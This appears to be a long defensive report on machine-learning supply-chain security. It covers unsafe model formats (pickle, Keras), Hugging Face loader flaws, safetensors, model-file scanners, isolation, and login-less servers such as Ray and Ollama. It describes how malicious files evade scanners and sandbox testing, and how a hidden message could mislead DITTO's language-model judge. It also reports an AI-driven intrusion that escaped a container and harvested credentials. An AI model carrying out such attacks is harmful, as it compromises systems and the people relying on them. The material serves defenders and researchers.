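Both increases were statistically significant (p ≈ 0.000000003 for Keras and p ≈ 0.005 for PyTorch). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the option had no effect on comfort. Four of the eight people who still worried about code execution with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists, although specialists made up only about a sixth of the group.

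The researchers suggest that the larger effect for Keras may have to do with the word "safe". They also suggest that participants learned the `weights_only` program needed separate code for the model's design, possibly from someone else, and may have counted that as a new risk, which it is.

The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, so the exact averages should not carry much weight. Participants also saw the same program with the option on and off, which may have made the option seem more important than it would in everyday work. Still, the drop from 44 worried people to 8 is large enough that it probably reflects a real effect. With the protections off, people were less comfortable with Keras than with PyTorch, even though both settings let a file run any code. Many may not have known that PyTorch would use unrestricted pickle.

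### Asking permission before running a repository's code

Hugging Face's `trust_remote_code` option, which lets a model author's Python files run, is off by default. The protection depends on the library requiring the user's approval before it runs any of these files, and then running only the files the user approved.

Mascellino reports that all three flaws in Diffusers arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another. It made two requests to Hugging Face and based the check on the first. If the repository changed between the two, the library could run code it had never checked. Zafran Security, which published the research, measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds. That attack worked only the first time someone downloaded a model, but a popular repository has so many downloads that some would probably fall within the gap.

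Another variant did not depend on timing, because the library skipped the check when it loaded a copy already on the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the gap in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code. It released that version on 1 May 2026, nearly three months before Zafran published its findings.

The fault in transformers is less serious. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes how versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 handle repositories that supply their own code for generating text. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws.) The library downloads the repository's Python file, writes it to a folder on the user's computer, and only then asks whether the user trusts it. If the user says no, the file does not run, but it stays in the folder.

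A Python file on disk does nothing until a program runs it, so this fault does not by itself give an attacker control of the computer. But Transformers keeps downloaded code in this folder for reuse, and CERT/CC warns that a later load of a model the user does trust might pick up the attacker's file. The risk is greater where people or jobs share the folder, as they might at the payments firm, because one person's refusal would not remove the file for the next person.

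When CERT/CC published the warning on 1 September 2026, it knew of no fix and had not received a statement from Hugging Face. CERT/CC recommended that users avoid using the affected function with untrusted repositories and periodically check or empty the folder. Other parts of transformers, including those that load a model's settings and design, require permission before downloading any code.

### Safetensors, byte by byte

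PyTorch, Keras and diffusers all had to restrict a loader that could run code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, needs no such restriction because the format has no way to reference a function.

Suppose the payments firm saves a small tensor called `w` with two rows and two columns. The first row contains 1 and 2, and the second contains 3 and 4. Each number takes up 32 bits, or four bytes, and the whole file is 88 bytes. The table shows the bytes that store these numbers in hexadecimal, where two characters stand for one byte.

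| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 64 bytes long |
| 9–72 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` followed by seven spaces | The header, in JSON |
| 73–76 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1 |
| 77–80 | `00 00 00 40` | 2 |
| 81–84 | `00 00 40 40` | 3 |
| 85–88 | `00 00 80 40` | 4 |

The loader first reads eight bytes that give the length of the header, with the least significant byte first. In this example, the length is 40 in hexadecimal, which is 64. The JSON text has 57 characters, and the software that writes the file adds seven spaces to make the length a multiple of eight. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives a 100 MB limit for the header, which prevents a file from making the loader process an enormous one.

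The header then gives the tensor's name, the type of number, the shape and the position of the data, counted from the end of the header. Four numbers of four bytes each need 16 bytes, which matches the positions 0 to 16. If the sizes didn't match, the loader would reject the file. After the checks, the loader can use the 16 bytes as they are. PyTorch's restricted unpickler lacked a size check of this kind until version 2.10.

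Unlike the JSON in a Keras file, a safetensors header cannot name Python code, so the word `print` in it could only be the name of a tensor. A bug in the loader could still cause trouble, as in any software that reads files, but the loader does much less than pickle's, and Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have examined the format.

The drawback of Safetensors is that developers can save only numerical information, as Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. The payments firm would have to keep the model's design in its own code and keep each version of that code with the right weights.

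Some models need no separate design. XGBoost, a library often used for tables of data such as payment records, builds every model from decision trees in the same general way. The library already contains the code for using the trees, so it can save a complete model as JSON with no code in it. However, the file leaves out some training settings. For work that needs them, such as training across several machines, XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle, which brings back the original risk.

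The safetensors format also provides no way to check whether the weights are the right ones. If someone changed byte 76 of the example from `3F` to `BF`, the first weight would be −1 instead of 1, and the file would still load without a warning. Anyone at the payments firm who can write to the model storage could make such a change, and the firm would need to compare the file's hash with one recorded earlier to notice it.

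### How far has PyTorch adopted safetensors?

Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, partly for safety and partly because it saves time with large models. A program can use the tensors directly from the disk without first copying them, and can read one tensor without loading the rest.

Hugging Face also made it easy to convert old models to safetensors. Anyone can ask its online tool to convert a PyTorch model in a public repository, and the tool sends the owner the new version in a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Casey and colleagues studied 43,596 of these requests and found that most owners had ignored them. In online discussions, some developers who did use the format reported errors when loading models or performance problems after conversion. Kellas and colleagues add that owners often keep the old pickle next to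 the new file, so a program can still load the riskier pickle.

PyTorch has gradually added support for safetensors. Version 2.8 introduced it for distributed checkpointing, which saves the state of a model that many machines are training together. The safetensors project moved to the PyTorch Foundation on 8 April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). Hugging Face said at the time that it was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself might use the format to save models.

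Version 2.13 made part of this change in July 2026. PyTorch (2026) announced that `torch.load` could now open safetensors files without a separate library and recognise the format automatically. The announcement marks the feature "API Unstable", meaning the way programs use it may still change. Nearly every new feature in the announcement has this label, so readers can infer little from it about safetensors in particular.

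The release notes for 2.13 describe only loading, which PyTorch lists under "Improvements". PyTorch's documentation still gives pickle as the default for `torch.save`, which writes files. The newest version, 2.15, came out on 28 October 2026. Its summary (PyTorch, 2026) focuses on communication between machines, speed and hardware support, and does not mention a new saving format.

Because `torch.load` accepts both formats, a program that calls it may still be reading a pickle, in which case its safety depends on `weights_only`. A team that wants to accept only safetensors can use that format's own library, which cannot read pickles. The payments firm would also need to change the line in its training job that saves the model. Otherwise the job would keep writing pickles after every upgrade.

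## How can a team screen or contain files in unsafe formats?

Some teams cannot yet give up pickle because a model they need comes in no other format. Suppose the payments firm wants to extract merchants' names from customers' dispute reports, and the best model is a Flair model available only as a pickle. Flair turns off PyTorch's restricted loader, so the firm needs another protection. It could scan the file first, load it under rules made for Flair, convert it to safetensors, or open it on an isolated machine.

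### Scanners that work from lists

A scanner examines a file without running it and warns about anything suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a simple version, which shows users the functions that a pickle imports. Most scanners also use the function names to flag suspicious files. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist of dangerous functions, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs, combines the two.

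A scanner that relies on a denylist catches only the functions on the list. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 malicious models, it missed nine. Five of them called dangerous functions that were not on the list. Three used a function that loads further data while the program runs, so the harmful part was not in the data that ModelScan scanned. The last had more than one stop instruction, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. A file can also evade a denylist by having a permitted function call a forbidden one.

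Adding names to the denylist catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models. One such name is `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Harmless YOLO image-recognition models use it to find one of their own functions, but an attacker can use it to find a dangerous one. Most of the 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" were YOLO models of this kind.

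Qin and colleagues compared the three scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The percentages leave out files that a scanner failed to read.

| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
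| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

PickleScan's zero is less impressive than it looks because the percentages do not count seven of the malicious files as misses. Those files had packaging that hid the pickle from all three older scanners, though a machine-learning framework would still find and run it.

False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. If one file in a thousand were malicious, PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files for each malicious one, and DITTO would flag about seven, based on the false-alarm rates in the table. People who have to dismiss hundreds of warnings will probably stop reading them.

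DITTO uses the framework's own loader to find the pickle, then follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out any risky import, call or change. It records what each of these would have done and gives the relevant steps to a language model, which decides whether they look like the normal rebuilding of a model. For one malicious file, this selection reduced 258 recorded steps to two.

DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model makes the decision. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide a message in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still detected the attack, but they call the test preliminary.

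### Hugging Face labelled two exploits "Safe"

Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners with files that exploited the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded the files several weeks after the flaws became public, without disguising them. Hugging Face ran four scanners (PickleScan, the antivirus program ClamAV, and tools from Protect AI and JFrog) and used the most severe verdict as the final label.

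| Uploaded file | Final label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit that used an unrelated function as a layer | Unsafe | Only Protect AI detected it |
| Keras exploit that used Keras's internal functions | None | Protect AI called it suspicious, but JFrog's scan never finished |
| Keras exploit in the older HDF5 format | Unsafe | Only JFrog detected it |
| Two Skops exploits | Safe | No scanner supported the format |
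| Skops exploit that contained a pickle | Unsafe | Protect AI and JFrog detected it |
| Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer | Unsafe | JFrog called them unsafe |

Protect AI had added rules for the first kind of exploit after the flaw the researchers found became public, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a new attack. Its rule for Lambda layers flagged harmless layers and missed a malicious one that opened a command shell from a `.keras` file.

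The "Safe" labels on the two Skops files are more worrying than the false alarms. Protect AI reported "No issue" for a format it had no rules for, and JFrog reported "not a model". A label such as "not checked" would have given users the information they needed. In the researchers' survey, 39 of the 53 participants said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face.

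### Files that scanners and loaders read differently

A scanner with a perfect list can still fail if it misreads the file. Pickle has no official specification. Instead, Python comes with three programs that read it: a loader written in Python, a faster one written in C, and `pickletools`, which lists a file's instructions without running them. According to Applegate and Kellas, all the public pickle scanners they knew of relied on `pickletools`. If `pickletools` stops with an error where a loader would continue, the scanner may never reach the malicious part of the file.

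Their tool, PickleFuzzer, looks for such disagreements by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random inputs. It generates valid pickles, gives each one to all three programs, and records when only some of them report an error. It also compares what the two loaders have in memory at the end.

PickleFuzzer found 14 kinds of disagreement in two runs, one lasting a week and the other 12 hours. Each kind appeared within ten minutes of the start of a run. Four could help a malicious file get past a scanner. Python's developers had fixed three of those four by the time Applegate and Kellas published their results in May 2026.

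In one demonstration, a file contained a number written in a form that Python accepted but PickleScan did not. PickleScan reported an error, then printed a summary showing zero scanned files and zero infected files. The file ran a command when Python loaded it. A script that checked only the number of infected files would have accepted the model, so a team should reject any file whose scan ends in an error.

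More disagreements probably remain. An experienced researcher who spent about 60 hours examining the same programs by hand also found 14, including four that PickleFuzzer had missed.

### PickleBall's rules for each library

PyTorch's restricted loader applies one default allowlist to every model, but PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate one for each library. It can do this because a library's source code shows what its models are made of, even if the program that trained a particular model is unpublished.

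To see how PickleBall works, suppose a library defines a class called `Model` that contains a tensor, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file.

1. The user names the library and the class that the model should belong to, usually from the model's documentation.
2. PickleBall reads the definition of `Model` without running it. The class has no `__reduce__` method of its own, so PickleBall adds `Model` to a list of permitted imports and puts the types of its parts, here the tensor, in a queue.
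3. It takes the tensor from the queue and finds the `__reduce__` method. It adds the function that reads weights to the permitted imports and also to a second list, of permitted calls. If the function's arguments had types of their own, they would join the queue.
4. When the queue is empty, the lists are complete. They hold two imports and one call.
5. At load time, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle loader and checks each import and call against the lists.

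If a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall creates an empty stand-in and keeps loading the file. The stand-in causes an error only if the file or the program later tries to use it. This lets some models work despite gaps in the lists. For example, some Flair models contain leftover training information that the lists do not cover but that isn't needed to use the model.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. It blocked all the malicious models, although Qin and colleagues later found that one of them was harmless. It loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8 per cent), and each produced the same output on a test input as when loaded with ordinary pickle. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the benign ones.

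The percentage of models loaded varies widely between libraries. PickleBall loaded every model from 11 of them and 17 of the 18 Flair models, so it would probably suit the payments firm. But it loaded only 19 of the 63 models from two YOLO libraries, which account for 44 of its 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, because a YOLO file may refer to a function by a shorter name than the one on the list. That should be possible to fix. A harder problem, according to Qin and colleagues, is that YOLO models rely on functions such as `getattr` that could be dangerous to allow.

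Making the lists took between 9 and 30 seconds per library, and a team needs to remake them only when the library changes. However, the researchers first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand, because their analysis software could not handle some features of Python. Models took 2.6 per cent longer to load on average. The researchers measured this against Python's slower loader, so the figure leaves out any time lost by giving up the faster loader written in C.

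An attacker could still try to do harm through code reuse, which means calling only the permitted functions but in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. PickleBall's lists leave some room for this because they allowed at least 61 functions for each library, while the models the researchers examined used between 2 and 11. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's restricted loader, but code reuse did defeat Keras's allowlist.

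### Converting a pickle without trusting it

Converting a pickle to safetensors protects users of the new file from any code in the pickle. But the converter has to open the pickle first, and if it uses an unrestricted loader, any malicious code runs during the conversion. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) audited safetensors and found that the project's own tool for converting PyTorch models could run arbitrary code.

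HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how an attacker could have exploited Hugging Face's online converter. The converter ran in a container that had internet access and held the access token of the bot that sends converted models to their owners. A malicious model could have stolen the token and proposed changes to any public repository in the bot's name. According to HiddenLayer, owners widely accepted the bot's proposals without dispute because they trusted it. Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignored such requests, which suggests otherwise, but Google and Microsoft had accepted some.

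HiddenLayer ran code on the live converter but did not take the token. It also built an imitation of the service and found that changes made by one job were still there for the next. An attacker could therefore have used one malicious model to tamper with models that other people converted later.

A converter does not need a token, internet access or anything left over from earlier jobs. The payments firm could divide the work into three jobs. The first downloads the pickle. The second runs on a new machine that has no network connection or cloud role and holds only the pickle and the conversion software. This job copies the tensors into a safetensors file, and the firm then deletes the machine. The third job opens the new file with the safetensors library, checks that the tensors fit Flair's design, and tests the model on dispute reports the firm has labelled itself.

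Malicious code in the second job could still write arbitrary weights into the new file. This adds little risk, because whoever made the pickle could already have put a backdoor in the weights, and conversion would preserve it. Recording the file's hash does not solve this problem either, because, as *Modelstamp* (2026) points out, a file that was already malicious when someone recorded its reference state can still pass a later check.

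Some software avoids opening pickles with an unrestricted loader. Docs.rs' *pt-loader 0.1.4* describes a converter that reads PyTorch files with its own parser under strict limits. The converter is at an early stage, and its developers warn that its behaviour may change. Hugging Face's server for language models used to convert pickles automatically, but since version 2.0 it has refused to do so unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, according to Hugging Face's *text-generation-inference documentation*. If the user does not entirely trust a model's author, the documentation recommends the online converter, which moves the danger off the user's own machine.

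### What isolation does and does not contain

If the payments firm had to use the Flair model in pickle format, it could keep the model on an isolated machine permanently. Malicious code there could not use the firm's shared role or send customers' data over the internet. But it could read every dispute report that the firm gave the model and falsify the model's answers.

Isolation also fails if code can escape from it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the malicious dataset in the July attack first ran code on a machine that processed datasets. According to Elastic, that code ran in a Kubernetes container. The attacker then took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had changed any public models. It did not yet know which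 AI model had driven the attack, but Fortune (2026) later reported that the attack used OpenAI's models.

A container shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on, so a separate virtual machine usually gives stronger protection. In either case, the machine should hold no credentials that an attacker who escapes could use.

A team can also run a model in isolation and watch what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents MOAT, a tool that opens a model in a container and records the program's requests to the operating system, such as to read a file or connect to a network. MOAT compares these requests with an allowlist of what a model normally needs. The allowlists for PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow together contain only 27 distinct entries, because models that use the same framework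 behave much alike. The method does not depend on the file format, so it can detect attacks in Keras files as well as pickles.

MOAT tested 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They did not examine the rest by hand, so the test does not show how many malicious files MOAT missed. They also left out 10,815 files, mostly because the test machine lacked software that the models needed.

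On PickleBall's dataset, MOAT missed 21 of the 80 models originally labeled "malicious". Eighteen of these did little more than print a message, and Digregorio and colleagues argue that they should count as harmless. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for damage to the computer, but a team might still want to know that a model file runs unexpected code.

A malicious file could also check whether it is being tested and, if so, do nothing suspicious. MOAT has no defence against this. Its developers know of no model files that do it, but Siddiq and colleagues report that most of the malicious code they identified in model repositories looked for signs of a virtual machine or similar environment. A model that passes testing could therefore still attack later, so the payments firm would need to keep the Flair model isolated after testing it.

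## Why do machine-learning servers ship without a login, and who is responsible?

A malicious model file does nothing until somebody opens it, but an attacker can send requests at any time to a server that accepts them from anyone, without the victim doing anything.

Suppose the payments firm can no longer train its model on one machine. Its platform engineers install Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Data scientists send programs, called jobs, to the cluster, and Ray divides the work among the machines. Until November 2025, Ray had no login of its own. It ran every job it received, because its developers expected that only an organization's own staff would be able to send one.

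Machine-learning servers ship without a login because their developers assume they will run on a trusted network. This trusted-network assumption leaves the operator, here the platform engineers, responsible for restricting access, for example with a firewall that blocks outside connections. The server then accepts commands from anyone inside that network. According to Ray's *Security* documentation page, Ray "expects to run in a safe network environment" and does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of malicious software.

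Shipping without a login suits the way many researchers work. A tool for experiments often starts out on one person's computer or a closed laboratory network, where a password takes extra setup and can cause an overnight job to fail. But if somebody runs the same tool on a cloud machine with a public internet address, strangers may be able to use it.

### Default addresses and logins in four tools

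The network address where a server listens partly determines whether a stranger can reach it. Every computer has a loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, that only programs on the same computer can use. A server set to listen at 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the computer belongs to, which may include the internet.

The table compares Ray with three other tools. MLflow records training runs and includes a model registry. Jupyter lets people write and run code in a web browser, and Ollama runs language models on the user's own machine. The Ray row describes version 2.60, and the others describe the tools as of 2025.

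| Tool | Default address | Default login | What an anonymous visitor could do if the server were reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Loopback, for the dashboard | A random token if a Python script starts the cluster; otherwise none unless the machine already has a token | Without a token, run any code on every machine in the cluster |
| MLflow | Loopback | None, though a password login is available | Read the records of training runs, and change or delete registered models |
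| Jupyter | Loopback | A random token | See a login page; run any code if the operator has turned the login off |
| Ollama | Loopback, but 0.0.0.0 in the official container image | None | Use the models, delete them or add others |

All four tools keep their main interface off the network when first installed on a laptop. The exposure usually comes later, when the user changes the address to 0.0.0.0 to reach the tool from a second machine. Jupyter still requires the token after this change, but anyone who can connect to MLflow or Ollama can use it.

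Containers make the looser address more common. Each container normally has its own loopback address, so even the machine running the container can't reach a server that listens only there. People who prepare container images therefore often set 0.0.0.0 in advance, and users of those images may never learn that anyone made the choice.

Jupyter's developers faced the same problem as Ray's, because a Jupyter server also runs any code it receives. They turned on a login by default in December 2016. Jupyter generates a token, a long secret string, and puts it in the link it opens in the user's browser, so the user hardly notices the login. This weakens the argument that logins slow research, at least for one person at one computer. Setting up a login is harder on a cluster, because every machine in it needs the same token.

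### The flaw that Ray's developers disputed

In late 2023, the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that developed it. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login. Anyscale explained in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) why it did not consider this a vulnerability "or even a bug".

Anyscale mainly argued that Ray exists to run other people's code. Anyone who can send a request to the dashboard can already ask it to run a program, so the "attack" gives them nothing that Ray wasn't built to provide. This argument holds if only colleagues can send requests, but if the dashboard is on the internet, the same feature lets anyone online control the cluster.

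The company also worried that a login might offer only a "facade of security" and that users who trusted it would stop protecting their networks. The company accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login in a later version.

The CVE catalogue marks a flaw as "disputed" when somebody contests it, without deciding who is right. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws, and that Google's open-source vulnerability database did not list the one in Ray, despite its severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A team that relied on such tools would have received no warning. Upgrading would not have solved the problem either, because no version of Ray had a login.

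Google's OSV database now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

### ShadowRay

In early 2024, Oligo Security discovered that attackers were exploiting the missing login, and named the campaign ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. This is consistent with the "thousands of servers" in its report's headline, which readers could easily mistake for thousands of separate victims.

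Most of the clusters were already running programs that mined cryptocurrency or gave an attacker remote control. Ray clusters attract miners because they often have expensive graphics processors. Renting one such machine from Amazon costs up to $858,480 a year, according to Oligo.

The clusters also held secrets that attackers could use to do more damage than mining. Oligo found database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker replace the owner's models. It warned that attackers could have stolen models or interfered with their training. Its evidence shows that they had the access to do so, but not that they did.

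MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public record of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The start date is less certain than it looks, because the first mining program that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, and September 2023 is when a server linked to that program began accepting connections.

According to TechTarget, Anyscale responded that it had received no reports of exploitation. Anyscale later acknowledged that Oligo had told it about attacks on some "misconfigured" clusters, and published a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. Clusters that Anyscale hosted for paying customers were not affected, because they had a login.

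Some operators of servers described as "misconfigured" had followed ready-made instructions, so the fault may not be theirs alone. Oligo found that many public templates for installing Ray in the cloud made its dashboard listen on every network interface. It also criticised Ray's official Kubernetes guide for encouraging people to expose the dashboard. To notice the risk, an operator following these instructions would have had to know more about network security than the people who wrote them.

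*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by attackers who may have been active since September 2024. They used Ray's own scheduling features to spread from one machine to all the others in a cluster. They limited their mining programs to about 60 per cent of the available processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice, and shut down those of rival groups that had broken into the same clusters.

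The attackers distributed their software through an account on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November the attackers were using GitHub instead. When GitHub removed their repository a week later, they opened another the same day. Removing accounts could slow the attackers for a few days, but it left the clusters open.

### How a website could reach Ray on a laptop

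CVE-2025-62593 showed that Ray could be vulnerable even when a developer ran it only at the loopback address, so the obvious advice after ShadowRay, to keep Ray off the internet, was not enough. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written on behalf of Anyscale, explains the flaw.

The weak point is the web browser. It runs on the same computer as Ray, so it can reach the loopback address, and it runs code from any website the developer visits. Ray's developers knew this and tried to block browsers by refusing any request with a label identifying the program that sent it as "Mozilla", the word that normally begins browsers' labels. But Firefox and Safari let websites change the label. Chrome does not, so this attack didn't work there.

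Browsers have a second protection, the same-origin policy, which normally stops a website from communicating freely with another site or with a program on the user's machine. The researchers who found the flaw got around it with DNS rebinding, which changes the computer that a website's name refers to. The browser then treats the malicious site and the local copy of Ray as the same site. An attacker could run commands on a developer's laptop just by getting the developer to visit a malicious page or see a malicious advertisement on another page.

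SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that the attack can also reach Ray on machines near the developer's. A firewall at the edge of the network might not stop this, because the requests come from a browser already inside it.

Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. The listing shows that somebody was attacking old versions of Ray nine months after the fix, but not how many people they attacked.

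Requiring a login token would have stopped the attack even without the fix. The malicious page could send a request to Ray, but it could not read or guess the token, so Ray would have refused it. The loopback address limits which machines can connect, while a token also limits which programs on those machines can use Ray.

An MLflow server is another trusted machine that can pass on an attacker's requests. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that attackers stole credentials through a critical flaw, CVE-2026-64849, that makes the server send requests to other systems on its internal network. Because the requests come from a trusted machine, systems that rely on the trusted-network assumption will answer them.

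### Ray's login becomes the default

Anyscale added the promised login to Ray two years after the dispute. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, said it would be "opt-out" at first, meaning on unless the user turned it off. But version 2.52 left it off by default, and users had to set an environment variable to turn it on. The security firm VulnCheck recorded this default as a flaw in its own right, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

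| Ray version | Release | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Until November 2025 | None |
| 2.52 | 26 November 2025 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 | 2 October 2026 | On by default for clusters on one machine, with the exception described below |
| 2.61 | Not yet out in late November 2026 | On by default for every cluster |

Ray 2.59 sets up a login by default in only one of the two usual ways of starting it. If a Python script starts a local cluster, Ray creates a token and uses it automatically. If the user starts the main machine from the command line and has no token, Ray displays a warning and starts the cluster without a login. The second way is common for clusters of several machines, where a break-in could do the most damage. In late November 2026, the newest version listed on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, was still 2.60.1.

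In version 2.61, that command will stop with an error instead of giving a warning. Users will still be able to run an open cluster, but according to Ray's documentation for the new version, they will have to turn the login off on every machine and every program that connects. If they miss one, the connection fails. This is a fairly strong form of secure by default, because users cannot leave a cluster open by forgetting a step.

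With this change, existing users will have to copy the token to every machine before they upgrade, or the machines will no longer be able to join the cluster. According to Oligo, Anyscale had earlier given this kind of disruption as a reason for delay.

Ray's token is also a simple form of login. All users of a cluster share one token, which never expires and which Ray stores in plain text. Unless the operator adds encryption, anyone who can observe the network traffic can copy the token. At the payments firm, all 34 employees would hold the same token, and each could run any code on the cluster. Ray's documentation still tells operators to isolate the network and to use separate clusters for work they need to keep apart.

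Many people will not get the new default for some time. The eight most popular versions of Ray, all between 2.53 and 2.58, made up about 53 per cent of its downloads in roughly the three months to October 2026, according to *ray* on pepy.tech, which tracks downloads of Python packages. These versions contain the fix for the browser attack but leave the login off. The figures do not show how many of the other downloads were of versions too old to have either the fix or the login. Automated systems made some of the downloads.

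### Internet scans and changes of default

If safer defaults work, internet scans should find fewer open servers after a default changes. MongoDB, a widely used database, offers some evidence from before the current wave of machine-learning tools. Early versions listened on every network and required no login. From version 2.6, released in 2014, its standard Linux packages listened only at the loopback address but still required no login.

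John Matherly, who founded the search engine Shodan, counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December. Many ran version 3.0, which used the safer address by default. Matherly concluded that many operators had changed the setting without putting a firewall in front of the database.

Both counts came after the change, and the total might have risen faster without it, so they don't measure how many databases it kept off the internet. But they do show the limit of a default that restricts only the address. Operators had a good reason to change the address, because a database is of little use if other machines cannot reach it, and once they did, nothing else protected the data. A login that is on by default, like Jupyter's, stays on after the address changes.

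Published counts for Ray vary too much for a precise comparison. On 28 March 2024, just after Oligo announced ShadowRay, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected machines worldwide. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in its headline that month. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign.

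The number of exposed servers probably grew, but the increase is unlikely to be as large as these figures suggest. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe it as tenfold, which does not fit a rise from a few thousand to 230,000. They also say that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, and publicity about ShadowRay may well have led to more of these. They do not say how many of the 230,000 would have accepted a stranger's job. All these counts come from before Ray turned on its login, so they cannot show whether the new default works.

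*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a broader scan by researchers at Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private network connections. They found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), less than a sixth of Oligo's count for Ray alone. Only 2 per cent had an HTTP login, which makes visitors identify themselves before the server responds. Some of the others may have checked for a key in another way, so fewer than 98 per cent may have been open.

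The evidence of misuse is more direct for Ollama. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* summarises a scan by the security firm Rapid7 on 10 November 2026, which found 7,675 Ollama servers on the internet. On 4,209 of them (54.8 per cent), the names of the stored models suggested that a stranger had been using the server. The names are indirect evidence, since owners could have chosen some of them. But even if Rapid7 misread half of these cases, strangers would have used more than a quarter of the exposed servers.

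A login gives little protection if the password is public. LiteLLM is a gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to language models from different companies and stores the keys to the organisation's accounts with those companies. Its documentation uses "sk-1234" as an example administrator key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 gateways on the internet accepted that key.

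*Off Guard* (Cohen and Shriki, 2026) describes the same scan, by the security firm Wiz, as finding gateways that accepted a default key or required no login. The two descriptions are compatible, since a gateway with no login would presumably accept any key. Wiz also found a flaw in one part of LiteLLM that let a visitor open a session with a made-up key, and confirmed it on hundreds of gateways. Some of the other nine-tenths of operators were therefore still exposed, even though they had handled the main key correctly.

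### Should the developer or the operator make the tool safe?

Anyscale reasonably feared that a login would create a false sense of security. With LiteLLM, for example, an operator who sees a login page may not realise that the key behind it is printed in the manual. But this is an argument only against shared default passwords, which Ray now avoids by generating a random token. Leaving out the login did not make operators more careful with their networks, as ShadowRay showed.

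The maintainers have a stronger argument when they say that a login cannot replace isolation. Login software has flaws too, and a firewall would have kept strangers from reaching the faulty part of LiteLLM. Saglam describes isolation and authentication as "complementary controls", so the disagreement is mostly about who should set them up.

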